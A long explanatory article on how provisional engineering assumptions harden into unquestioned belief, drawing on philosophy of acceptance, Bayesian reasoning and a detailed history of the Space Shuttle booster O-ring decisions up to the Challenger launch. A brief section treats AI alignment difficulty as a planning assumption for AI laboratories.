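# How working assumptions harden into unquestioned belief in engineering organizations

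## What a working assumption is and how it can turn into a belief

Engineers seldom know everything they need to know before they start building, so they write provisional answers to the open questions into the plan. A working assumption is a proposition that a group acts on so that work can proceed, while knowing that nobody has established it. Most working assumptions do no harm, because tests confirm some and refute others, and the plan changes to match. But sometimes a working assumption hardens, which means that people start treating it as an established fact even though nobody tested it or the tests were inconclusive.

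Researchers have studied how working assumptions harden into beliefs mostly after disasters. Two of the best-known cases are NASA's loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, after years of damage to the rubber O-rings in shuttle boosters, and of Columbia in 2003, after years of strikes by foam from shuttle fuel tanks. The same worry now extends to companies that build advanced AI, whose staff have to plan around an unsolved problem.

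### Accepting something without believing it

Philosophers call thinking a proposition true "belief" and relying on it "acceptance". According to L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), someone who believes a proposition p is disposed, when the question comes up, "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p". Someone who accepts p has a policy of treating it as given and using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not it feels true.

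William Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, builds on Cohen's definitions and stresses that people have more choice over what they accept than over what they believe. Nobody can decide on the spot to believe that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts. But the captain of a football defence can decide to accept that the other side will run the ball up the middle, and line up his players for it, while knowing that he can't predict the call.

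In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Michael Bratman (1992) argues that a belief goes with a person from one setting to the next, whereas practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something for one task and not for another. His main example is a building project. The owner has to decide now whether to do all the work at once or in two stages, and each subcontractor can give only a range of likely costs. Running out of money halfway would be very bad, so the owner assumes that every bill will come in at the top of its range and checks whether there is enough money on that basis. To use invented figures, if three subcontractors each quote $20,000 to $30,000, the owner plans for $90,000. But if someone offered the owner a bet on the actual total, with the closer guess winning, the owner would be foolish to say $90,000 and would probably say something near $75,000,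 because the owner accepts the higher figure for planning without believing it.

Besides the unequal consequences of error, Bratman gives other reasons for accepting what one doesn't believe. One is that people need to cooperate, which matters a great deal in engineering. The team that designs a bracket cannot start until someone tells it what load to design for, and if each team used its own best guess, the parts would not fit together. Another reason is that some plans cannot begin without an assumption. Bratman's example is a soldier who doubts that he will survive the day, says so in a letter, and then plans his afternoon as if he will survive. Both the builder's and the soldier's assumptions are reasonable, but the risks of forgetting that they are assumptions differ. The builder's figure is pessimistic, so people who come to believe it will be somewhat more cautious than necessary.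 The soldier's assumption is optimistic, so he may stop taking cover if he forgets his doubts.

Fabio Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* argues that acceptance doesn't need a category of its own, because ordinary beliefs and goals already explain Bratman's cases. On this view, the builder uses the $90,000 figure simply because the builder believes top-of-the-range bills are unlikely but possible, and badly wants to avoid bankruptcy. This is a fair point about economy of theory, but the study of organizations doesn't need to settle it. On either account, the builder, if asked, would still say that the bills will probably be lower, while a person for whom the assumption has hardened would no longer say so.

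Alston also distinguishes accepting a proposition from adopting it as a working hypothesis. The football captain might only be adopting a hypothesis, since he can act on a guess without taking a stand on whether it is true. Cohen's and Bratman's broader usage counts both as acceptance. That usage suits engineering records better, because a design document shows what a team relied on but rarely shows how confident anyone was that it was true.

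### How the one slides into the other

People can accept something without believing it, but acceptance can turn into belief, partly because people usually stop questioning what they have accepted. The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example that goes back to Bratman. Someone about to climb a ladder tests it in a few ways, accepts that it is stable, and goes up. New evidence or a new risk can reopen the question, but a climber who has stopped checking is less likely to find new evidence, as is a team that has closed an item on its list.

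Habit may also turn a working assumption into a belief. Alston remarks that a person who at first only accepts a religion can come to believe it as he or she gets more deeply involved. He has no data for this, but the same thing could happen to an engineer who has used one figure in every calculation for five years.

Laura Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* describes the psychology of accepting a proposition that conflicts with one's own belief. The person has to notice each time her belief is about to steer her reasoning, block it, and use the accepted proposition instead. This takes continuing effort, and Soter expects her to lapse into her old belief when she is distracted or busy. Her account therefore suggests that when an engineer who privately doubts an assumption is under pressure, the doubt should return rather than the assumption harden into belief.

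Assumptions most likely harden despite this because the people on a project change. An engineer who joins in the fourth year never had the original doubt. She reads the assumption as a line in a specification, among a hundred others that really are established, and has no contrary belief to suppress. If this is right, a group's assumption can harden even though no member ever changes their mind.

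### Four signs of hardening

Soter also notes that someone who believes a proposition and someone who accepts it with complete success could reason and act in exactly the same way. Teams are meant to act on their working assumptions, so an outsider can't conclude that an assumption has hardened just because a team acts on it. The outsider has to look at how the team treats the assumption over time. An imaginary team, for example, is designing a fuel valve for outdoor use but has tested it only at room temperature. Four signs would suggest that its assumption about the valve had hardened.

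1. The hedge disappears from documents. An early design note has "we assume, pending cold tests, that the valve seals". A later one has "the valve seals", and nobody ran a cold test in between.
2. People forget the conditions under which the assumption held. Another team picks the valve for a site with hard winters and cites the room-temperature tests as support.
3. Nobody has the job of rechecking it. The first plan gave the cold tests to a named engineer with a date. The engineer moved to another project, the date passed, and no one inherited the task.
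4. People explain contrary results in ways that save the assumption. A valve leaks on the test stand and the report blames a bad batch of seals. The next one leaks and the report blames the technician who fitted it.

Each of these signs can be innocent. A hedge should disappear once the cold tests come back clean, and there is no point in paying someone to recheck a settled question. The signs indicate hardening only where the file holds no evidence that would justify the change. The fourth is the hardest to judge, because some batches are bad and some technicians are careless, and a team that gave up its design at every odd result would never finish anything. Such explanations should raise suspicion when nobody tests them or when every leak gets a new one.

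In *Organizational disasters*, Chun Wei Choo (2008) reviewed research on disasters in organizations, drawing on examples as different as the collapse of Barings Bank and the withdrawal of Merck's drug Vioxx. He traces missed warnings to difficulties in how organizations handle information. On that view, a contrary result may leave an assumption unchanged simply because it never reaches anyone who could connect the two.

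### From test data to briefing

One such difficulty is normal in large organizations. Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes it on without the evidence or the doubts behind it. March and Simon (1993) called this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations*, first published in 1958.

For example, suppose a valve is tested in twenty runs at room temperature. It seals in nineteen and leaks slightly in one, and nobody finds out why. The test engineer writes a two-page summary saying that the valve sealed in 19 of 20 runs and that the one leak was minor. She puts the temperature in an appendix. Her head of department has to combine thirty such summaries and reduces this one to a sentence: "Testing indicates that the valve seals reliably." Someone then prepares a briefing for the director who will approve the design and gives the valve one row in a table, with the entry "sealing: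 verified".

No one in this chain lied or did anything unusual. Each reader had less time than the one before and wanted to know what the tests meant. But the director can't tell from the word "verified" that there was an unexplained leak, or that every run took place in a warm room. She can trust the people below her or send for the raw data, but she can't send for the data on everything. Organizations have to accept uncertainty absorption to make decisions at all. It also produces the first two signs of hardening, even when no one has changed a belief, because summaries leave out the hedge and the conditions.

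The director may be quite confident that the valve seals, and given what she has seen, her confidence is reasonable. The engineer two floors down may still have doubts. Whether the organization believes that the valve seals therefore depends on whom you ask.

### Counting one test five times

The test summarized in the department's report will also be summarized in the design review, the safety file, the annual plan and the bid for the next contract, and a reader who sees it in all five documents may mistake it for five separate pieces of evidence.

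A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Philosophers and statisticians often put degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains the scale by way of bets. Someone who thinks a proposition three times as likely to be true as false should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true, so that person's degree of belief is 75%. Odds of 3 to 1 and a confidence of 75% are the same thing. The rule for taking in new evidence, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is simplest in terms of odds:

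new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the assumption is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a reader starts out undecided about whether the valve seals in service, with odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. The test result had a 60% chance of occurring if the valve seals in service and a 30% chance if it doesn't, so it favours the assumption 2 to 1. The reader's odds become 2 to 1, or 67%, which leaves the question far from settled.

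Now the reader treats each of the five documents as an independent test. The odds double each time, reaching 4 to 1 (80%) after the second document, 8 to 1 (89%) after the third, 16 to 1 (94%) after the fourth and 32 to 1 (97%) after the fifth. The reader has gone from a mild leaning to near-certainty, although all five documents rest on the same test.

The mistake is in the ratio. Once the test has happened, the annual plan is equally likely to mention it whether or not the valve really seals, so the mention has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A later document can add evidence only if its author did new work, such as going back to the raw data and ruling out a faulty gauge. Five independent tests, each favouring the assumption 2 to 1, would justify the full 97%, so the number alone doesn't show whether a reader who reached it had good grounds for it.

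Growing confidence in an assumption is justified when the evidence was more likely to turn up if the assumption is true than if it is false, and when people count that evidence only once. Suppose a valve with a good seal always works without trouble, while one with a poor seal does so nine times out of ten. One trouble-free use then favours the good seal by only 1 to 0.9, which raises an undecided reader's confidence in it from 50% to about 53%. Ten trouble-free uses in a row, if they are independent, raise it to about 74%. That increase is justified, but it is much smaller than the one people tend to feel after ten good days in a row.

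A team can be justifiably 97% sure that the valve will seal and still treat the question as open, just as many people find it natural to say that someone with a ticket in a large, fair lottery can be 99.99% sure of losing and still not regard the matter as settled. But someone who sees only the team's schedule can't tell how sure the team was. In Cohen's account, acceptance is all or nothing. A team either builds its schedule on the assumption that the valve will seal or it doesn't, and the schedule looks the same whether the team is 67% or 97% sure.

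### Alignment difficulty as a working assumption

Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Alignment difficulty is how hard this is to achieve for advanced systems, which nobody has established. It could be low enough that ordinary testing and correction will work, so high that no current method would work on a sufficiently capable system, or anywhere in between.

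An AI laboratory still has to assume something about how hard alignment is, for much the same reason that Bratman's soldier has to assume he will be there in the afternoon. It must decide how many researchers to put on alignment, how long to test a model before release, and what test results should stop a release. If alignment is easy, a year's delay wastes money and lets a competitor take the lead. If it is very hard, releasing on schedule could be reckless. The laboratory can't avoid the question by leaving it out of the planning documents, because it will still set a release date, and any date makes sense only for some levels of difficulty.

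The laboratory's assumption is also harder to test than the valve team's, which the team could have checked within a week by putting the valve in a freezer. The laboratory cannot run a comparable test on a system that does not exist yet. It will probably have to use its assumption about alignment difficulty for years before anything settles the question, while staff come and go and summaries accumulate.

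## How damage to the Shuttle booster seals became acceptable, 1973–1985

From the Space Shuttle's first flight in 1981 until the loss of Challenger, NASA and its contractor Thiokol assumed that if the first rubber seal in a booster rocket joint failed, the second would hold. In 1984, after hot gas had damaged several seals, they also began to assume that the damage could not go deeper than a limit they had calculated. Engineers questioned both assumptions in writing, but managers kept using them.

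Most of what outsiders know about how the seal damage became acceptable comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), which collected memos, review charts and testimony after the disaster. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, uses many of the same documents but argues that the investigators judged earlier decisions with hindsight, and that Marshall's managers had studied the joints and honestly concluded that they were safe. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people honestly believe an assumption once it has hardened.

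### The joint

NASA gave Thiokol the booster contract in November 1973, mainly because of its low costs. The evaluation board had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design, but selection officials liked its joints. Each had two seals with a test port between them, which made it simple to check for leaks. Marshall, the NASA centre in Alabama that oversaw the work, had never managed a solid-fuel motor project.

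Thiokol shipped each booster by rail from Utah in segments, and crews stacked them at the launch site in Florida. At each joint between segments, called a "field joint", a steel tongue (the tang) on the upper segment slid into a groove (the clevis) on the lower one. Steel pins, 177 per joint, locked the two together. Two O-rings inside the clevis, rubber loops about 12 feet across and 0.28 inches thick, sealed the joint. Putty filled the space between the rings and the burning fuel. Another pair of O-rings sealed the joint where the nozzle met the case.

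The rings had to move to seal. As the Commission described the design, gas pressure at ignition would push the putty forward like a piston, and the air ahead of it would force the primary ring into the gap between the tang and clevis. If the primary ring failed, gas would reach the secondary ring and press it into the gap in the same way. Pressure took about 0.6 seconds to build, and the rings had to seal early in that period. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rubber.

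Thiokol had based the joint on the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had an excellent record. But the Shuttle's designers intended its O-rings to take most of the pressure, with only putty in front of them, whereas the Titan's single O-ring sat behind tightly fitting insulation and was not meant to bear that load. To make room for a backup ring, the Shuttle's designers also lengthened the tang, which made the joint bend more easily, and this bending would later stop the backup ring from working.

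### The joint opens, 1977–1980

In September 1977 engineers tested a steel case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The tang and clevis bent apart, by as much as 0.052 inches at the primary ring, as a Thiokol engineer later recalled. The engineers had expected them to bend towards each other and squeeze the rings tighter. The case walls were thinner than the joints and bulged outwards under pressure, which levered the joints open, an effect engineers called "joint rotation". It was especially bad for the secondary ring, which would have to seal later than the primary, when the gap was wider.

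Both rings leaked in the test, but only towards the end of twenty pressure cycles. Thiokol's engineers concluded that the repeated cycles had damaged the rings, whereas a flight motor would fire only once. They may well have been right, but Thiokol scheduled no test to find out. When another test case leaked oil past its rings in 1978, the company blamed repeated cycles again. Explaining contrary results in a way that saves the assumption, without testing the explanation, is one of the four signs of hardening.

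Some of Marshall's engineers resisted. In October 1977 Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. In January 1978 he warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure" in a memo signed by his branch chief, John Miller. In a second memo a year later, also signed by Miller, Ray called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" and reported that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal altogether. The Commission found no reply to Miller from the engineer he had addressed the memos to. In February 1979 Ray took the data to two seal manufacturers. According to *Casing Joint Design*, a chapter of the House of Representatives' investigation, officials at one, Parker Seal, thought the ring was working "beyond its intended design" and suggested a different type of seal.

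The engineers lost the argument largely because whole motors had fired on the test stand seven times by early 1980 without leaking. Marshall's managers gave these firings more weight than the water tests, and they trusted Thiokol's experience with solid rockets over that of their own staff, who mostly knew liquid-fuelled engines. But the test motors lay on their sides, and workers crawled through them after assembly to pack extra putty into any holes. A joint with a poor seal might have passed under those conditions almost as often as a good one, so by the odds rule each success should have raised confidence only a little. Managers who cited the firings in support of flight joints overlooked the test conditions, which is another of the four signs.

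The dissenters wanted a better joint on hardware that Thiokol had yet to build, but they did not ask NASA to ground the Shuttle. In Cohen's terms, they accepted the existing joint without believing in it. Miller said afterwards that someone in his position didn't push superiors into a corner. His colleague Ben Powers recalled that after repeated refusals the engineers "had to do the best we could with the joint that we had".

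### A backup on paper

NASA rated each Shuttle part by what would happen if it failed. "Criticality 1" meant failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. "1R", with R for redundant, meant the part had a backup, so disaster required both to fail. In November 1980 NASA rated the field joint 1R.

In the text under that rating, Thiokol was much less confident. It wrote that once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum expected pressure, nobody could verify the backup, and it was "not known if the secondary O-ring would successfully reseal". Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the Shuttle programme, told the Commission that he would have read this as a 1. Anyone who looked up the entry could still see the hedge, but a manager who saw only the code would have missed it, just as the director in the valve example saw only "sealing: verified".

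People disagreed about what the second ring was for. A committee reviewing the Shuttle's readiness in 1980 gathered from a telephone call that the second ring's main purpose was to help test the first, and that redundancy was not a requirement. George Hardy, then Marshall's booster manager, called that idea "totally foreign to me". The committee also asked for a pressure test with one ring removed and for full-scale firings with the fuel at 40 to 90°F. NASA replied that the tests it had done or already planned were enough.

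New tests in 1982 finally persuaded Marshall's management that Ray had been right about joint rotation. On December 17, management changed the joint's criticality rating from 1R to 1 and listed the effect of a leak as "loss of mission, vehicle and crew". Up to this point, management was learning from the evidence and revising its official position to match.

Under its new rating, the joint did not meet a NASA rule that such systems must survive a single failure, so it needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Aldrich and a colleague said NASA approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied this, but he said people in the programme thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had".

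Thiokol supplied a paper to justify flying with only one dependable ring. It cited the Titan's record and the successful tests. But its author, Howard McIntosh, also included a measurement suggesting that the joint opened too little to unseat the secondary ring. He later told investigators he had hoped to get back the joint's "R", the label for a redundant seal.

Managers above him also kept counting on the backup. Glynn Lunney, who ran the Shuttle programme in Houston when NASA granted the waiver, testified that he had been "operating on the assumption that there really would be redundancy most of the time". The Commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked whether experience had shown this. Lunney answered, "No, I don't know of any experience showing that."

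His position had some basis. NASA's ratings assumed the worst conditions, so a 1 could fairly mean that the backup would fail only in some joints, such as those where small errors in the dimensions added up badly. *The Challenger Accident* reports that nearly all the engineers at Marshall and Thiokol expected the secondary ring to work in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, before the gap had opened far. But they had not established how often the bad cases would occur. "Most of the time" was a guess, and the waiver didn't mention it.

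Much of the paperwork never reflected the change. Problem reports at Marshall and Thiokol continued to list the joint as 1R, and Marshall's tracking system still did so on March 7, 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. In February 1985 Thiokol's charts for Marshall called the secondary ring "a redundant seal using actual hardware dimensions". The disappearance of a hedge from documents is another of the four signs. It took an unusual form here, because people were presenting the backup as a fact two years after NASA had officially withdrawn its claim that there was one.

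### A limit for the damage

The second assumption began with damage that the design did not allow for. After the second flight, STS-2, in November 1981, engineers took the boosters apart and found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The gas had passed through a hole in the putty and struck the rubber as a narrow jet. Marshall's engineers blamed humid weather for making the putty tacky, and planned to refrigerate it before use.

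Before each launch, NASA held flight readiness reviews that began at the contractor, went up through Marshall, and ended at headquarters. Nobody raised the STS-2 erosion at the reviews for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. That erosion remained the deepest in any field joint until Challenger's last flight.

In February 1984 the tenth flight, 41-B, came back with erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol analysed the erosion. It reasoned that gas would stop flowing at the ring once the pressure on both sides of the putty was equal, limiting the erosion to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in the motor. In March, managers at Marshall and headquarters agreed to fly the next mission and accept some erosion.

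The gap between those two numbers is 0.005 inches, a margin of less than 6%. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager from November 1982, later described the margin to the Commission as a factor of two and a half. He was dividing 0.125 inches, which a ring had survived in another test, by 0.053 inches, the worst erosion in a field joint so far. The readiness reviews had instead compared what a ring could withstand with the erosion that might occur, which left hardly any margin.

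Several people objected at the time. Keith Coates at Marshall complained that Thiokol hadn't shown how well a damaged ring would seal, and called its plans for solving the problem "very weak". George Morefield, an engineer at another booster contractor, knew the Titan's history and told Mulloy he thought the Shuttle joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's. In April 1984, NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a formal review of the seals, due at the end of May. Thiokol sent a plan, and the finished review reached headquarters in August 1985.

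By then the language describing the damage had changed. The Commission's flight-by-flight record shows what engineers found in the joints and how managers described it at the next headquarters review.

| Flight | Deepest damage to O-rings | At the next headquarters review |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches, field joint | No mention |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 0.040 inches, field joint | "Acceptable" |
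| 41-D, August 1984 | 0.046 inches, nozzle joint; first soot past a primary ring | "Allowable" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 0.038 inches, field joint; heat reached a secondary ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inches, nozzle joint; secondary ring eroded 0.032 inches | "Closed" |
| 51-I, August 1985 | 0.064 inches, nozzle joint | "Within experience base" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | 0.039 inches, nozzle joint | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

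Every row in the table records an anomaly, a result that the original design did not predict. Mulloy later explained that because NASA had accepted erosion and had come to expect it, erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly". The sociologist Diane Vaughan later built a theory on this kind of redefinition.

### The leak check makes things worse

After stacking the segments, crews pumped gas into the space between the two rubber rings to test whether they sealed. But the putty could hold back 50 or even 100 psi by itself, which could hide a faulty primary ring. Engineers therefore raised the test pressure in steps to 200 psi, which blew holes through the putty. The holes remained, and at ignition they channelled hot gas onto the rubber.

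The Commission found O-ring damage in the nozzle joints on 12% of flights with a 50 psi leak check, 56% with 100 psi and 88% with 200 psi. Each group contains only eight flights, and by the Commission's list of flights the middle figure should be five in eight, or 63%, though the trend is the same. Other things changed over the same years, including the brand of putty and how often Thiokol reused the steel cases. Still, the pattern was strong enough to investigate, and nobody at NASA or Thiokol did the simple tabulation. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of quality assurance, later said the pattern "just jumps off the page at you" when the data are laid out properly.

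The engineers understood the mechanism. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote in April 1984 that the higher leak-check pressure might increase erosion. He and his colleagues preferred a ring that had passed a proper check, even if it then suffered some damage, to one that might never seal. That was a sensible trade if the damage had a known maximum, so the justification for the leak check now also depended on the erosion limit.

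### The cold flight and the 0.171-inch ring

Flight 51-C launched in January 1985 with its seals at 53°F, the coldest of any flight so far. Hot gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, and a secondary ring showed heat damage for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely. It added that the flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". It also took the damaged secondary ring as proof that the backup worked.

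Mulloy took Thiokol's eighteen-page analysis to a Marshall review on February 12. Nine days later, at headquarters, he used only one or two charts. A videotape of the headquarters meeting shows that he mentioned the erosion depths aloud, but neither temperature nor the doubts about the second ring came up. One of the grounds for accepting the risk was "redundancy". This is a clear example of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption.

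In June 1985, Thiokol opened the left nozzle joint from flight 51-B and found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches of rubber. The secondary ring had held but had lost 0.032 inches. In February, Thiokol had predicted maximum losses of 0.070 and 0.004 inches for rings in that position. The primary ring lost more than twice its predicted maximum, and the secondary ring lost eight times its predicted maximum.

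Mulloy and the engineers reasoned that the limit applied only to a ring that sealed. They concluded that this one must have been faulty from the start, and that the putty had hidden the fault because the crew had checked the joint at only 100 psi. Crews would now check nozzle joints at 200 psi, as they already did with field joints. Mulloy and the engineers therefore considered the field-joint analysis still valid.

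Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that the ring from 51-B "showed you that your analysis on the nozzle joint wasn't any good", so the field-joint analysis should at least have been suspect. Mulloy replied with the explanation about the leak check.

The explanation was plausible, but it added a condition that nobody seems to have taken into account. "Erosion cannot exceed 0.090 inches" became "erosion cannot exceed 0.090 inches if the ring seals", and whether the ring would seal was the main thing anyone needed to know. The 200 psi check could not settle that, because it pushed the primary ring the wrong way, towards the inside of the motor. At ignition the ring still had to travel back across its groove before it could seal, and the check didn't test that movement. All four nozzle joints that had flown after a 200 psi check turned out to have erosion, although Thiokol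 may not have opened two of them by the time of the July review. Contrary evidence had again led to an explanation that preserved the assumption, and this time the explanation also obscured the condition that the ring had to seal.

Mulloy came to agree. In an interview two years after his testimony, he said that if the engineers had made one "fatal error", it was treating a destroyed primary ring and a damaged secondary ring as acceptable for flight.

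### A launch constraint that did not stop launches

In July 1985, after 51-B, Mulloy placed a formal launch constraint on the nozzle joint. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, a constraint stayed in force until someone had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for every flight that followed, six in a row before Challenger's last. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report such constraints to the programme office in Houston, but it did not report this one.

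Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint meant managers had to "address" the problem at each readiness review. When Rogers asked whether that meant thinking about it, Mulloy said no, it meant presenting data on whether the latest damage was within past experience. The test in the definition was whether the damage would happen again, but Mulloy's was whether it looked like earlier damage. Flights with eroded rings could pass his test indefinitely, and each one widened the experience against which he compared the next.

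### The warnings of summer 1985

Thiokol had meanwhile tested how fast an O-ring springs back when the metal pressing on it moves away. Engineers squeezed a ring between plates, then drew the plates apart about as far and as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes.

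The secondary ring had to be ready within the ignition period of about 0.6 seconds, but even the result at 75°F suggested that it could be out of action for four times that long. Engineering consultants to the House committee seriously questioned how well the bench test represented a real joint. But it was the most direct test yet of whether the secondary ring would follow the opening gap, and the result went against the assumption. Thiokol sent Marshall the figures on August 9 and said it had no reason to suspect that the primary ring would fail once the pressure had settled.

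Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring specialist, drew a different conclusion. On July 19 he had tried to form a team to fix the seals, but the attempt "virtually failed", according to his account published by the Online Ethics Center. On July 31 he wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the company had "mistakenly accepted" a position of flying "without fear of failure" while it looked for a solution. He wrote that if a field joint failed as the 51-B nozzle joint had, it would be a "jump ball" whether the second ring held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". His boss stamped the memo "company private", and few people saw it before Boisjoly read it to the Commission.

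On July 23 Richard Cook, a budget analyst at headquarters, also warned that flight safety "is still being compromised by potential failure of the seals", as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported after the accident.

On August 19 Marshall and Thiokol finally gave headquarters a full briefing. They reported erosion in 5 of 111 primary rings in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. On one chart they listed the field joint as the "highest concern" and gave a high probability that the secondary ring could not seal late in ignition. They called the lack of a good second seal "most critical" and asked for faster work on a remedy. They also concluded that "it is safe to continue flying existing design" if crews did the 200 psi check and kept the joints clean and properly squeezed.

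Thiokol's draft of the briefing had said that lower temperatures made the sealing problem worse, but Marshall evidently had that sentence removed. Otherwise the briefing was thorough, and the Commission judged that headquarters had heard enough to require corrective action before the next flight, which launched eight days after the briefing.

NASA and Thiokol were working on the joint. In July Marshall had ordered 72 new steel segments with an added lip to stop the joint from opening, and by the end of August Thiokol had listed 63 possible changes to the field and nozzle joints. But none of this was urgent if the existing joint was safe. Thiokol, which had 2,500 employees, gave its seal team five full-time engineers. Robert Ebeling, who managed the team, began a report on October 1 with "HELP!" and said that others were delaying the work "by every possible means". He had come to think that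 Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. He told his fellow team members this but, as he later acknowledged to the Commission, not "the right people".

In December, Marshall's director of engineering wanted old items off the problem-tracking list, and Thiokol asked to close the O-ring entries, though it had not fixed the joint. When Rogers asked Russell why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Closing the entries would end the flight-by-flight review, leaving nobody responsible for rechecking the problem, which is the remaining sign of hardening. On January 23, 1986, Marshall's system recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy said that this was a clerical error and that it had kept the constraint from coming up in the reviews for Challenger, but the House committee pointed out that those reviews had taken place before January 23. On January 27, the eve of the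 launch, Thiokol's engineers raised the O-ring problem again by telephone.

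## The Challenger launch decision and the first explanations of it, 1986–1998

The engineers' telephone call nearly stopped the launch. NASA had called off an attempt that day, January 27, because of high crosswinds, and had set the next one for 9:38 the following morning. The mission had already been postponed three times between December 23 and the failed attempt on the 27th, according to *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006).

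The people involved later described that evening to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. They disagreed more about the tone of the discussion than about the order of events.

### The night of January 27

Forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit for about eleven hours. At two in the afternoon NASA's managers discussed the cold's effect on the launch pad's drains, showers and fire-suppression system, but nobody mentioned the booster seals. But an hour earlier Lawrence Wear, who ran the booster motor office at Marshall, had asked a Thiokol manager whether the cold worried the company, given what it had said after flight 51-C. The question reached Utah, where Ebeling called the engineers together. He recalled that they were "very adamant" about the danger, because the forecast temperatures were far below any they had data for.

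Allan McDonald, Thiokol's booster director, was at the launch site in Florida. He relayed a forecast of 22°F before dawn and about 26°F at launch, and told his colleagues that the launch temperature should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

On a first call at 5:45, Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood Thiokol to be advising a delay, and suggested telling Aldrich, who ran the Shuttle programme in Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought that Thiokol was only raising questions, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

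The main call began at 8:45 and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease around it, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. He compared it to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". If the primary ring failed after the first 0.17 seconds, the opening joint might keep the backup ring from sealing too.

Boisjoly's main evidence was flight 51-C, whose seals had been at 53°F. Hot gas had blackened the grease behind the primary O-ring along an 80-degree arc of one joint and a 110-degree arc of another. Someone objected that gas had also passed an O-ring on flight 61-A in October 1985, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that flight 61-A had left less soot, and that it was lighter. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

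Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then gave the company's advice not to launch with the seals below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any flight. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who managed the booster programme at Thiokol, for his view, and Kilminster backed the engineers.

Mulloy argued that NASA had been flying since 1982 on the understanding that the joint had only one dependable seal, and that Thiokol's charts didn't change the rationale for flying. He also objected to adding a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old rules. He recalled arguing that with a 53°F limit, "we may not be able to launch until next April". Hardy, by then Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

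Mulloy's objection had some merit. 53°F was the coldest case in Thiokol's records, not a measured limit. In two laboratory tests, a full-size ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. McDonald could see why NASA disputed 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the bottom of the motor's qualified range. Mulloy answered that the 40°F applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because that much fuel would stay warm through hours of extreme cold even if the seals did not.

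At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer who had worked on the ring tests, put a pad in front of the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. According to Boisjoly, Mason then asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".

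Four managers, including Lund, agreed to launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary didn't. These were the two old assumptions about the joint. NASA had officially withdrawn the second in 1982, and Mulloy had just defended the launch without relying on it.

Kilminster read the new recommendation at about eleven. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke. In Florida, McDonald went on arguing and said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Around 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area. They didn't mention the seals, which Mulloy considered a matter for his own level of management and already settled.

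Challenger launched at 11:38 the next morning. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

### How the burden of proof moved

Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its motor was ready to fly, but that night its engineers were trying to show that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund testified. He said he should have noticed the switch but didn't until days later.

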